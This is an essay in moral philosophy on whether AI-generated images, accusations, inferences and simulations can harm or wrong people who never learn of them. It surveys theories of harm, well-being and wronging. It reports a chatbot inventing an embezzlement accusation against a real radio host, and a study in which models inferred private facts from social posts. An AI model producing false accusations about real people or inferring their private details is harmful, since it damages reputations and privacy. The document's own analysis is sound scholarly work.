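# Can AI systems wrong people who never learn what was generated about them?

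## The question, four test cases and the terms

Generative AI systems produce images, statements, profiles and simulations of real people. Someone can ask an image generator for a picture of a colleague. A chatbot answering a question about a lawsuit can name a person, accurately or not, and a model given a stranger's posts can infer roughly where she lives. An output's subject is the person it depicts, describes or imitates. Often the subject never learns that the output exists. Whether it can still harm or wrong her is a question of moral philosophy and partly of law, since courts have to decide what a plaintiff must have suffered to win a case.

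This puzzle is older than AI. Most people would say that someone who reads a friend's diary and puts it back exactly where it was has done something to the friend, but it is hard to say what if the friend's life goes on just as before. "What you don't know can't hurt you" and "he had no right to do that to her" both sound like common sense, yet here they support opposite answers. AI systems have made such cases easy to produce and have added a new kind, in which no human chose the content or ever reads it.

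The creator is the person who prompts a system to produce an output, and the developer is the company that builds or runs the system.

### Four test cases

Case A comes from the philosopher Carl Öhman, who put it forward in 2020. A woman posts pictures and videos of herself online. A man feeds them into an AI system and makes a sexual image of her, without her permission, for his own use. The technology guarantees that she can never find out, that nobody else can receive the image, and that nobody else can know it exists. Kirkpatrick (2026) added the last condition in *Deepfakes at Face Value*. These deliberately artificial conditions rule out humiliation, blackmail and lost jobs, so any remaining objection has to rest on something else.

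In case B a chatbot tells one reader that a real man embezzled money. The reader does not believe it, and the man never hears of it. Something similar happened to Mark Walters, an American radio host. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link. Riehl kept trying, and it then produced a summary in which the suit concerned embezzlement by the group's treasurer, whom it identified as Walters. Within an hour and a half Riehl knew that this was false. He was very unlikely to believe it, because he sat on the group's board and knew that chatbots make things up, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. Unlike the man in case B, Walters found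 out, and he sued. He admitted in his deposition that the output had done him no damage, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI.

In case C a model reads someone's public posts, infers that she is ill, and stores the inference in a file that nobody ever opens. No single post has to mention the illness. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, tested this kind of inference on 50 invented users with a total of 500 posts and 1,569 images. They modelled the invented posts on a private collection of 11,243 real ones from 318 accounts. Only 8 percent of the private facts that the invented posts gave away were stated openly in a post, while 63 percent depended on clues spread over several posts, such as part of a map in a delivery screenshot and a station on the way home. Their own system, which forms guesses and then checks them with tools such as map search, scored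 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards precise answers and gives sensitive facts more weight. The best system they compared it with scored 0.44. Their main examples are homes, workplaces and daily routines, whereas case C concerns an illness.

In case D, a firm builds a simulation of one of its employees, tests decisions on it (a new manager, a change of shift), reads its reactions, and deletes the results. The real employee never learns of this. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) proposes such a platform for whole organisations. Each simulated worker would be based on personnel records, which give the person's role, team and reporting line, and on psychometric test results. The simulated workers would change from one workday to the next, and management could question them at any time.

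### Learning, seeing and later effects

Someone who says that a secret output "never affected" its subject may mean that she never learned of it, that nobody else saw it, or that nothing later happened to her because of it. Any one of these can be true without the others. In an essay for The Point, Lowry Pressly uses the example of a retired judge in Kieslowski's film *Three Colors: Red* who listens in on his neighbours' phone calls, records nothing and tells no one. A young woman named Valentine catches him at it and goes to warn one of the neighbours. There she sees the man's wife, then his daughter secretly listening to the same call, and decides to keep quiet. At that point three other people have heard the man's private conversation, he has learned nothing, and his life has not changed. Pressly also imagines a bored hacker on the far side of the world who watches everything a person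 types and never does anything with it.

Pressly identifies the assumption that usually links the three ideas, which is that a person who never finds out about an intrusion has not had her life affected in any way that matters. For AI outputs this is often a bad assumption. A recruiter who reads a chatbot's invented accusation and rejects the application has changed the applicant's life, though the applicant will probably blame a weak CV. A person can also learn about an output that had no audience, as when the man in a case like A confesses to the woman.

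"Nobody else saw it" needs a rule about who counts as someone else. A person counts if he gets something about the subject that he did not supply, but not if he gets exactly the content he asked for. The man in case A does not count, because the picture was his idea. The reader in case B counts because he asked about something else and got an accusation, and the managers in case D count because they asked a question about the employee and got an answer. The rule could instead exclude whoever typed the prompt, but then case B would have no audience, which seems strange when one man has just read that another is a thief.

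| Case | Does the subject learn of it? | Does anyone else see it? | Does anything later happen to the subject because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Private sexual image | No | No | No |
| B. Accusation that the reader does not believe | No | Yes, one reader | No |
| C. Inferred illness in an unopened file | No | No | No |
| D. Simulated employee | No | Yes, the managers who ran the test | Only if the results changed a decision |

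A case is sealed when the subject never learns of the output, nobody else sees it, and it has no later effect on her. Cases A and C are both sealed. The set-up of case A makes discovery impossible, but the file in case C stays closed only by chance, since a data breach or a curious employee could have exposed it. Whether a case is sealed therefore depends on what eventually happens. Someone who stores such a file can't know at the time that the case will be sealed, which limits how far anyone can use that as an excuse.

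Case D's entry is unsettled because deleting the results does not make the managers forget them. If they drop a plan because the simulated employee reacted badly, the real employee keeps her old shift and never knows why. If they would have made the same decision anyway, the simulation makes no difference to her.

### Harm

To harm a person is to make her life go worse for her. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg defend an account very close to this everyday idea, on which an event harms someone just when it adversely affects her well-being. They contrast it with two more technical rivals. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. On the causal account, an event harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state.

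The accounts differ in odd cases. Johansson and Risberg imagine the Joker spraying tear gas into one of Batman's eyes when he would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman would have been worse off without the spraying, so the counterfactual account implies that it did him no harm, which is hard to believe. Case D could easily be similar. Suppose the managers, after consulting the simulation, cut the employee's hours by a fifth, but would otherwise have cut them by half. The counterfactual account implies that the cut does not harm her. On Johansson and Risberg's account it presumably does, since it still negatively influences her well-being. The causal account has trouble with painless killing. Being dead is arguably not bad in itself, so if a "bad state" must be bad in itself, the account implies that the killer has done no harm.

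Choosing among these accounts does not fully settle sealed cases, though, because each leaves open what makes a life go well or badly. If a person's well-being consists only in how her life feels to her, the image in case A does not affect it on any of the three accounts. If her well-being also includes things she need not notice, such as whether other people respect her wishes about her own body, the image might lower it without her feeling anything. The experience requirement is the claim that nothing can harm a person unless it affects her experience. An unfelt harm is one that never affects its victim's experience, and defining the term leaves open whether any such harms exist.

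### Wronging and owed duties

In English, "wrong" can mean bad conduct, as in "he did wrong", or a wrong to somebody, as in "he wronged her". Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, separates the two. "X did wrong in doing A" mentions one person and a standard that he failed to meet. "X wronged Y by doing A" mentions two people and places the fault in the relation between them. In his example, it would be wrong to kill a woman called Sylvia to move up one place on the waiting list for law school, and common sense holds that it would be just as wrong to kill her for organs that could save five patients. On Thompson's reading, this is because the killer would owe it to Sylvia not to kill her, and the good he could do for others does not by itself release him from that duty.

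A smaller example, from de Kenessey (2019), may be clearer. Someone who gleefully stamps on another person's sandcastle behaves badly and also wrongs the person who built it.

It also seems possible to act badly without wronging anyone. Thompson imagines lying to a man who is prying into matters that are none of his business. The liar hardly wrongs him, yet may rightly be ashamed of lying. Thompson writes, "You are the occasion, not the victim, of my fall." *Does it matter whether we do wrong?* (2015) argues instead that we would do better to drop the idea of simply acting wrongly and consider only who wrongs whom. On that view, if the woman in case A has no complaint, there is no moral charge against the man, whereas Thompson, following Joseph Raz, would still allow one.

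May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, defines a duty owed to someone as a duty that an agent owes to some party, whom the agent would wrong by violating it. To wrong a person is to break a duty that one owes to her. Each definition relies on the other, and they leave open what makes a duty owed to one person rather than another. May discusses three kinds of theory. Roughly, on a control theory the duty is owed to whoever can waive it, on a demand theory to whoever has the standing to insist on it, and on an interest theory to the person whose interests it serves. Stroud, in *Relational Wrongs and the Demands of Justice*, still finds the grounds for attributing relational wrongs obscure. The choice of theory could matter a good deal in case A. The woman could surely have given the man permission, which is the kind of power a control theory requires, but it is harder to name an interest of hers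 that a sealed image damages.

The subject has a complaint of her own only if someone has breached a duty owed to her. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* explains that the person owed the duty is the one who should receive any apology and redress, and who has the power to forgive. If the man in case A has behaved badly without wronging her, he may have reason to be ashamed and to stop, but he has no particular reason to apologise to her. If he has wronged her, he owes the apology to her alone, and a bystander cannot forgive him on her behalf.

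This sits awkwardly with sealed cases, where the woman never gets to accept an apology or refuse one. If the whole point of owing duties to particular people lay in the repair that follows a breach, a breach that nobody could ever repair would look like an empty form. Still, people do have complaints that they know nothing about. An accountant who steals from a client without leaving a trace owes her the money from the day he takes it, whether or not she ever checks the books. (The client, of course, is poorer, and the woman in case A seems to have lost nothing of that kind.)

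One person can harm another without wronging them. For example, a candidate who wins a job fairly may make his rival's life go worse without breaking any duty to her. The main dispute over case A is whether one person can also wrong another without harming anyone, which philosophers call a bare wronging.

Thompson's relation also needs an agent at each end. The subject is clearly an agent, but it is doubtful that an image generator or a chatbot is one. If such a system cannot owe anybody anything, a complaint about its output has to be against the creator or the developer. This is already difficult in case B, because the creator never asked for an accusation and the developer had never heard of the man.

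## Whether an event a person never experiences can harm them

The argument that an output in a sealed case cannot harm its subject has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An event harms a person only if it makes her life go worse for her.
2. An event makes a person's life go worse for her only if it affects her experience.
3. In a sealed case, the output never affects its subject's experience.
4. So in a sealed case, the output does not harm its subject.

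Premise 1 restates the definition of harm and premise 3 follows from the definition of a sealed case, so the dispute is about premise 2, the experience requirement. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, holds that an event affects someone's experience if her experience would have been different without it. That makes the requirement weaker than the proverb that what you don't know can't hurt you. An applicant who loses a job because of a chatbot's false claim about her, without knowing why, may spend the next year in work she dislikes, and that can count as harm under the requirement. The argument does extend to case B, which isn't sealed, because the accused man's experience is what it would have been without the accusation.

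Hedonism is the usual basis for the requirement. Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. If they are right, an event that doesn't change someone's pleasures or pains can't make her life better or worse. But a person can accept the requirement without accepting hedonism. Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, accepts that only what affects experience can alter well-being, but holds that novelty, compassion and a sense of self-understanding can add to a life apart from any pleasure they bring. A standard objection to hedonism is that it ranks a very simple life above a rich one if the simple life is more pleasant. Someone convinced by that objection can drop hedonism and keep premise 2.

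The philosopher Christopher Belshaw reaches a similar verdict on secret outputs without relying on experience. On his account, harming someone involves either an adverse intrinsic change, meaning a change in her own condition, or preventing a beneficial one. A change in how she stands to other people or things is never enough. Suppose a solvent damages a man's liver and he dies in a car crash before he has any symptoms. The experience requirement implies that the solvent did not harm him, because his experience was no different, but on Belshaw's account it presumably did. Undiscovered betrayal and slander change what is true about a person without changing her own condition, so Belshaw concludes that, contrived cases aside, they harm nobody.

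Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives an example of a merely relational change. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. For Belshaw, the unopened file in case C would be much like the cut cheek, since all that has happened to the woman is that a server now holds a guess about her.

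Money is an awkward case for this account. An accountant who secretly steals from a client changes only what the client owns. Usually the client also misses out on something she would have bought, such as a better house or a holiday. But if she would never have touched the money, Belshaw seems committed to saying that the theft did not harm her, which many people would find absurd. He could reply that the theft is wrong for other reasons. Part of the disagreement may also be about the word "harm". Heathwood reports Fred Feldman's suspicion that an event might be bad for a person without harming them, and warns against focusing too much on the concept of harm.

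### Secret betrayal and the experience machine

Nagel's *Death* (1970) describes a man whose friends betray him, and whom people ridicule behind his back and despise while treating him politely. He never suffers because of it. The experience requirement implies that none of this is a misfortune for him, and Nagel thinks an assumption with such drastic results needs a defence. Shelly Kagan later turned the example into a story about a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them were deceiving him for their own gain.

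Nagel also argues from what happens when such a man finds out. Discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy, which seems reasonable. He thinks the natural explanation is that the discovery hurts because betrayal is bad. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it is painful, it would be hard to say what the pain was about. He had also already rejected the restriction that Belshaw needs, arguing that some goods and evils are irreducibly relational and that a misfortune such as deception can lie partly outside the victim's own condition.

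The argument from discovery does not show that an event a person never experiences can harm them. When a woman learns that a guest has read her diary, her anger may be reasonable because he had no right to read it, whether or not her life was going worse before she found out. This explanation works if one person can wrong another without harming them. Nagel's other main example, an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant, doesn't show it either. The injured man does not mind, but his experience is very different from what it would have been, and his brain has changed. On both Heathwood's version of the requirement and Belshaw's account, the injury can therefore count as a harm.

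The best-known attack on premise 2 is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes two versions. In Nozick's 1974 version, the machine gives a person any experiences she wants for two years at a time, and in his 1989 version, she plugs in for life. She would have the full experience of writing a great poem or of loving someone who loved her back, and she would not remember having plugged in. Everyone else could use the machine too, so nobody outside would need her. In a 2014 study by Weijers, 84 percent of participants said they would refuse, and in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, 71 percent did. Philosophers usually infer that contact with reality is good for people in itself, since that best explains why so many prefer it even though the machine offers more pleasure.

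Several experiments cast doubt on that explanation. De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave, and only 13 percent chose reality. If people simply valued reality, it shouldn't matter much which side they started from, so De Brigard concluded that many of them just preferred to stay where they were. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) suggests that risk aversion also influences the choice. Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half of her life in a machine, and 55 percent picked the machine. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study resisted some part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine might malfunction. Löhr (2018) found failures of imagination in 46 percent of the philosophers who preferred reality and in 39 percent of the laypeople who did.

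David Boonin, whose book *Dead Wrong* argues that people can be harmed by things they never experience, has a good objection to the reversed surveys. The surveys stipulated that leaving the machine would wipe the person's memory, which gives anyone a strong reason to stay. *David Boonin*, Timmerman's (2022) review of the book, calls this a fatal flaw.

Newer versions of the thought experiment avoid the choice about moving by having people compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one in the real world and one in a machine, and judge which is better for the person living it. When Rowland ran such a survey in 2017, more than 90 percent said that a stranger should choose the real life. But he did not let anyone answer that the two lives were equally good, the answer a hedonist would want to give. Even a better survey would have what the encyclopedia calls the freebie problem. The two lives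 are equally pleasant, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should prefer the real one.

Sealed cases have this structure. Suppose someone compares two lives that feel the same, except that in one of them the file from case C sits on a server. She will probably prefer the life without the file, but she gives up nothing by choosing it, so her preference is weak evidence that the file makes a life much worse, or worse at all. The experience machine also takes away nearly everything a person does with other people, while the woman in case C keeps her friends and her work, and most of what she believes about both is true. Someone could decide that the experience machine refutes hedonism and still think the file is harmless.

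Kagan's businessman is more useful here. Nobody in the story has to choose between staying and leaving, so a preference for staying can't explain the reaction to it. Disapproval of the deceivers may still influence judgements of how well his life went. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a similar worry about comparing identical lives, where the real life does some good in the world and the life in the machine does none.

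### Interests, desires and lists

Anyone who thinks the businessman's life went badly needs to explain what made it go badly. Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, starts from the lawyers' idea that to harm someone is to invade one of her interests. She has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Welfare interests are in things that people need for almost any goal, such as health and enough money, and a person has some of these interests whether or not she wants the things themselves. Ulterior interests come from a person's own longer-term aims, such as writing a book or raising a family. Wanting something badly isn't enough to give someone an ulterior interest in it, so most football fans who haven't bet on the match have no such interest in their team's victory. Feinberg requires a fairly deep and stable want, for something that the person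 can reasonably hope for and can influence by her own efforts.

In a later passage, quoted in Kultgen's *Posthumous Repugnancy* (2022), Feinberg imagines that someone spreads a libel about him in a group whose good opinion he values, and that he never learns of it. He holds that the libel still injures him, because he has an interest in having a good reputation as such, as well as in avoiding embarrassment or loss of income. As Kultgen points out, the example shows at most that an event can harm someone who is unaware of it. The group may have started to treat Feinberg differently, which would have changed his experience. To test the experience requirement, the example has to add that the libel made no difference to his experience.

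In Case B, the only reader did not believe the accusation, so the man's reputation did not change. If he suffered an unfelt harm, it must have been to something other than his interest in a good reputation.

Parfit's essay divides theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils her desires, while on objective list theories some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit illustrates the difference with a man who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If the deception is perfect, the man believes he has what he wants, and on a theory based only on states of mind, this is as good for him as actually having it. On a desire-fulfilment theory, his life goes worse because he wanted people to be honest with him and they weren't.

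Parfit also raised a well-known problem for desire theories. He imagines meeting a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. Philosophers usually call the case "the stranger on the train", because the two meet on a train in an earlier version in the same book. If the fulfilment of any desire makes a life go better, the recovery has improved Parfit's life, which he finds implausible. His remedy, the Success Theory, counts only a person's desires about her own life.

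The boundary between wishes about one's own life and other wishes is hard to draw. Parfit imagines a parent in exile who will never hear news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this isn't bad for the parent on the Success Theory, because his wish for the child to live is about the child. But if the children do badly because of how he raised them, his own life has gone worse, since he wanted to be a successful parent. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, thinks the restriction excludes too much. Some people's wish for their team to win is as strong, and as important to who they are, as many of their wishes about themselves, and a victory seems good for them. Feinberg uses football to support nearly the opposite conclusion. The problem still has no generally accepted solution.

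Boonin uses an argument about desires to conclude that the dead can be harmed, but his first two premises also apply to the living. The first is that one person's act can harm another without the other feeling it. The second is that if this is possible, then frustrating a person's desire harms that person. Boonin supports the first premise with a couple, Bob and Carol, who have agreed to be monogamous. Carol cheats, and this never affects Bob's experience in any way. Boonin expects most readers to agree that she has harmed him. For those who don't, he compares Bob with Rob, whose life is identical except that his partner is faithful, and appeals to the thought that, other things being equal, it is better for Bob's life to go the way Bob wants. He defends the second premise by ruling out other explanations of the harm, such as that Carol has given Bob false beliefs.

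Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, gives a reply to each premise. Someone who thinks in terms of duties can say that Carol acts wrongly because she breaks a promise, and stay neutral on whether she harms Bob. Someone who accepts an objective list can agree that Bob's life goes worse, but say this is because he lacks an honest relationship, which would be bad for him whatever he wanted. Chan notes that the second reply still implies that Bob is harmed by something he never experiences. The first does not, although Boonin still concludes that there is strong reason not to do such things.

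Another oddity is that the harm seems to reach Bob the moment Carol cheats, however far away he is, although no physical cause travels that fast. Boonin answers that Carol's act makes it true that Bob lacks what he wants, and that making something true is different from causing it. Timmerman suspects that this is a better argument against desire theories than for them, and Belshaw would surely agree. Timmerman also thinks that Boonin's case will mostly persuade people who already share his starting judgements about cases like Bob's.

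### The Desire Principle in cases B and C

Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, states the principle behind such arguments precisely. According to the Desire Principle, an act or event E harms a person if that person wants a proposition P to be true and E makes P false. P can be any proposition, such as "Charlie empties the litter box tomorrow". The principle gives only a sufficient condition, so other things may also harm people, and its defenders can limit it to certain desires. Because it covers events as well as acts, it can apply to case B, where no human chose the accusation.

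What it implies about an output depends heavily on which proposition the subject wants to be true.

| Case | What the subject wants to be true | Does the output make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| B. Accusation that the reader does not believe | People who know of me think I am honest | No, the reader's opinion has not changed |
| B. Accusation that the reader does not believe | Nobody reads that I am a thief | Yes |
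| C. Inferred illness in an unopened file | Nobody knows about my illness unless I tell them | No, nobody has opened the file |
| C. Inferred illness in an unopened file | No company keeps a record of my illness | Yes |

People rarely settle on one of these wordings. If asked whether she minded companies guessing at her health, the woman in case C would probably say yes, but she might mean that she didn't want anyone to read the guesses or use them against her. If she meant either of those, the unopened file doesn't go against what she wanted.

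Limiting the principle to desires about the subject's own life seems to help, since each output is about its subject. An accusation against a man is more plausibly his business than a stranger's recovery is Parfit's. But Parfit also warns against passing off a wish about something else as a wish about oneself. The exiled parent, for example, could say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. "I want to be a person about whom nobody stores a guess" may be the same trick. If a stored guess is no more a part of the woman's life than the cut cheek is a part of Confucius's, her wish is about the contents of a server, even though they include her name.

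Boonin requires that P be relevant to B's life, but it is hard to say what counts as relevant. Heathwood mentions another option, which is to count the frustration of aims. Parfit only hoped that the stranger would recover, whereas someone who makes a wish known in order to get it fulfilled has acted on it. This fits Feinberg's condition that a person must be able to influence the outcome. A woman who has set her accounts to private and written to a company asking it not to profile her has made privacy one of her aims. If the company profiles her anyway, it defeats her efforts, and it seems fairly plausible that this harms her even if she never finds out. But her neighbour, who feels the same way and has never acted on it, would then suffer no harm from an identical profile. This is an uncomfortable result, since the neighbour may have done nothing only because she didn't know there was anything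 she could do.

Desires also change. Asker discusses Chris, who for years wants to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday. His taste changes shortly before the day, and his friends play him the easy listening music he now prefers. If his old wish was for rock music whether or not he still wanted it, the Desire Principle implies that his friends have harmed him. Similarly, a student might want no company ever to guess at her health, but no longer mind when a model does so twenty years later. Boonin would accept that the guess harms her life as a whole, though not the rest of it from then on. Asker prefers to amend the principle so that desires a person has abandoned do not count, while those she has lost involuntarily, for example through sudden cognitive impairment, still can.

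### Subjects who have never thought about AI output

Many people have no view about what a model might infer from their photographs. If the principle applies only when a person has a relevant desire, it is most likely to exclude the outputs that their subjects know least about.

One reply is that general desires cover particular cases. If a man wants nobody to accuse him of crimes he did not commit, a chatbot's false accusation goes against that desire even if he has never heard of chatbots. This reply works well in case B but less well in case C, where the woman's general desire is probably that strangers not know about her illness, and they don't.

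Another option is to ask what the subject would want if she knew the facts. Parfit states desire theories in roughly this form, so that something is bad for a person only if, knowing the facts, she would want to avoid it. The difficulty is that learning the facts would change her situation. Heathwood explains in his guide to Parfit that, on the approach Parfit favours, how well off a person is in a scenario depends on the desires she has in that scenario. In a sealed case she has no desire about the file, and any desire she would form on learning of it belongs to a scenario in which the case is no longer sealed. A defender can count informed desires anyway, but that is a different principle from the one Asker states.

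Feinberg's welfare interests look more promising, because people can have them without wanting anything. Privacy could plausibly be one, since it helps people to keep jobs and friends. But a welfare interest matters as a means to other goals, and a file that nobody opens doesn't make the woman less able to pursue hers.

Objective lists avoid the problem most directly. Parfit's examples of things that might be bad for people, whatever they want, include betrayal, manipulation, slander, deception and the loss of dignity. The accusation in case B is at least close to slander, so on such a list it might harm the man even though his reputation survives. Nothing on the list obviously fits case C, unless having a machine infer one's illness is a loss of dignity, which would need a separate argument. Heathwood describes one such argument, by Barbara Baum Levenbook, that degradation is bad for a person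 in itself. Her example is a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma. Almost everyone agrees that something terrible has happened to her, whether or not she finds out. The example is closer to the private image in case A than to the file, although the abuser touches the victim and the man who makes the image does not.

The standard objection to objective-list theories of well-being, due to Peter Railton, is that what is good for a person must connect with something she would find at all attractive if she were rational and aware. Otherwise her own good would be alien to her. The same presumably goes for what is bad for her. This objection does little to show that most secret outputs are harmless, since a man accused in one would surely mind if he knew. It has more force when the subject would not care even if fully informed, because the claim that the output makes her life worse does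 look strained in that case.

AI systems can produce so many outputs that they also raise a problem for any view on which unfelt harms add up. Kultgen imagines Rosa, who has a wonderful life and a mild wish that people speak only well of her after her death. A small cult then speaks ill of her every day for perhaps thousands of years. If each insult harms her a little, the total eventually outweighs everything good in her life, and Kultgen concludes that harm after death is impossible. The same problem could arise much sooner for a living person. If chatbots produced 1,000 false sentences a day (an invented figure) about a happy and popular actor who never learned of them and whose life was otherwise unaffected, she would, on such a view, suffer 365,000 small harms in a year. It is very hard to believe that any number of such harms could make her life not worth living.

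A defender can say that a desire fails only once, so the first false sentence does all the harm and the other 364,999 do none. That is a strange result if the person objects to those sentences too. Kultgen also points out that some desires seem to fail repeatedly, such as the desire that one's friends be honest. A better answer may be to limit how much harm the repeated frustration of a single desire can add up to, but that limit needs some justification beyond the wish to avoid the conclusion.

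### Harm as a risk

Someone who accepts the experience requirement can still object to secret files because they might leak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies hold one private file on each of a million people, and that each file has a 1 percent chance of leaking. The expected number of leaks is 10,000. People lose jobs and friendships because of leaks, and a hedonist can count those losses as harms.

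If the files leak independently, the number that leak will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 10,000. If they all sit in one database with a 1 percent chance of a breach, the expected number is the same, but either every file leaks or none does. In both cases, each of the million people has a reason to object to the risk before anyone knows which files will leak.

No files leak in the sealed case, however. Under the first arrangement, about 990,000 files never get out, and on the experience requirement none of them harms its subject. Creating them was reckless, and the subjects were lucky. Case A doesn't even involve recklessness, because Öhman's conditions set the chance of discovery at zero, so even a million files would carry no risk of discovery.

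The argument also makes the objection depend on how much harm each leak does. If each file is worth 1 unit to the company and each leak does 50 units of harm to its subject, the company gains 1,000,000 units and the subjects can expect to lose 500,000, so the files do more good than harm. If a leak does 500 units of harm, the expected loss is 5,000,000 and the files should not exist. Better security can reverse that again, since a leak rate of 0.01 percent means 100 expected leaks and 50,000 units of harm. This may be roughly the right way to think about medical guesses. For sexual images it seems to miss the point, since a woman's objection to a colleague having such pictures of her would largely remain if he encrypted them more carefully.

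Fear of leaks is also a felt harm, and people may worry about files they only suspect exist. But a woman who worries about profiling in general would worry just as much if one particular file had never existed. On Heathwood's reading of "affects", that file makes no difference to her experience, though the practice of keeping such files does. Fear of leaks is therefore a much stronger objection to the practice than to any single secret file.

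Risk may also explain part of the reaction to secret betrayal. Secrets often come out in real life, so people who hear about the businessman may imagine him learning the truth even if the story says he never does. The resistance Weijers found among people who refused the experience machine makes this a reasonable suspicion, though his study was not about betrayal. It's harder to believe that risk explains the whole reaction. If the woman in case A did learn of the image, her first objection would probably be that the man had no right to make it, not that someone might have hacked his laptop.

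## How someone can be wronged without being harmed

The objection that the man in case A had no right to make the image is about what he was entitled to do, not how the woman's life went. If it is a good objection, she could have a complaint even if people can be harmed only by things that affect their experience. Many philosophers think there are bare wrongings, in which someone is wronged but not harmed. Their evidence is mostly a handful of imagined cases in which one person breaks a duty to another without affecting the other's life.

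### The standard cases

The best-known example comes from Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, and Healey (2017) quotes it at length in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*. Ripstein imagines letting himself into a house while the owner is out, using burglar's keys that don't damage the lock, and napping in the owner's bed. He brings lint-free pyjamas and a hairnet, and he weighs too little to wear out the mattress. The owner loses only the decision about who sleeps there. Ripstein uses such cases against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. He would replace it with a "sovereignty principle", which bases the limits of state power on each person's independence.

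*The Good Promise-Keeper*, a Moral Apologetics commentary on a book by John Hare, recounts a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot in which an anthropologist promises a man in Malaya never to photograph him. Later he could take a valuable picture and get away with it. Foot thinks his obligation isn't absolute, but that it doesn't disappear just because breaking the promise would be harmless. Taking the picture wouldn't involve entering a home or touching a body, and his duty exists only because he made the promise. The case is an awkward model for case A, although both involve a picture, because the man in case A promised nothing.

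In *The Wrongness of Rape*, Gardner and Shute (2000) describe a case in which a man rapes a woman who is unconscious from drink or drugs. He uses a condom, causes no injury and tells nobody, and she never learns of it. To remove any later effect, they add that a bus kills him as he leaves, which would have happened anyway. They conclude that the rape does not harm her, because nothing in her life changes, but that it is still a serious wrong.

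Gardner and Shute's main argument starts from victims who know what happened. Many feel humiliated or lose their trust in men, and Gardner and Shute consider these reactions reasonable. A reaction can be reasonable only if there is something to react to, so the basic wrong must exist before anyone reacts to it, and even if no one ever does. Nagel argued in nearly the same way about betrayal, but he concluded that it is a misfortune for the victim, while Gardner and Shute conclude only that the act is wrong.

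*Rethinking the Wrong of Rape* (2021) disputes the claim that this woman is unharmed. Gardner and Shute treat trauma as depending on how the victim later judges what happened to her. The 2021 paper draws on neuroscience to argue that trauma includes the nervous system's automatic responses to a threat, which need no judgement. That may well be right about real assaults, but it matters less to the argument about bare wronging, because few people who condemn the rape would change their minds if they learned that this woman's nervous system had not responded.

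There is more disagreement about secret watching. Doyle (2009) argues in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* that covert watching or listening is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it, and that Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor fail to show otherwise. He thinks voyeurism can do grave harm once it comes to light, and that it then deserves severe punishment. He also admits that the intuition against undiscovered voyeurism is stubborn. Draeger (2011), in *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong*, calls voyeurism "something of a moral misdemeanor" and points to deceit and the breach of conventional norms as well as harmful consequences.

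Gerald Foos, who owned a motel near Denver and reportedly spied on his guests for decades, had a cruder version of Doyle's argument. As Boonin recounts, he insisted to the journalist Gay Talese that the spying was "harmless" because the guests were unaware of it. But Talese was writing a book about him, which undermined that claim. Doyle's view also seems to make wrongdoing depend heavily on luck. If two motel owners drilled the same hole and watched the same couple, but only one left a diary that somebody later found, only that one would have done anything wrong.

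Pressly would deny that secret watching is harmless. He thinks that who a person is depends partly on how others see her, so if a hacker secretly discovers that she is fascinated by graffiti art, she can no longer be someone without that interest in the hacker's eyes. Even if Pressly is right, this gives little reason to think the woman in case A is harmed, because the man learns nothing about her by making a picture of something she never did. Nobody learns anything in case C either.

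Bare wrongings can also differ a lot in seriousness. Gardner, in *Reasonable Reactions to the Wrongness of Rape*, compares the undetected rape with a promise that everybody promptly forgets. Breaking that promise hardly matters, because the main reason to keep a promise is often that somebody is relying on it, and here nobody is. But the rape still outrages readers who know that it caused no trauma, and Gardner takes this as evidence that it is a very serious wrong even without the trauma. So even if the man in case A does wrong the woman, the wrong could be as slight as breaking the forgotten promise or much closer in seriousness to the rape.

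### Owens's explanation

Ripstein's nap seems to go against no interest of the owner's. This is a problem for what David Owens calls the injury hypothesis, the idea that an act wrongs someone because it goes against one of her interests. Owens's book *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) gives the explanation that Kirkpatrick later applied to deepfakes, and Taylor (2013) sets out how it works in a review with the same title.

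Owens distinguishes two kinds of interest. A non-normative interest concerns what actually happens, such as not being injured or being able to rely on other people. A normative interest concerns what people must or may do, or what it makes sense for them to feel. A homeowner has a non-normative interest in keeping her windows unbroken. If Owens is right, she also has a normative interest in having the authority to decide whether a visitor may come in, even if no one ever tries.

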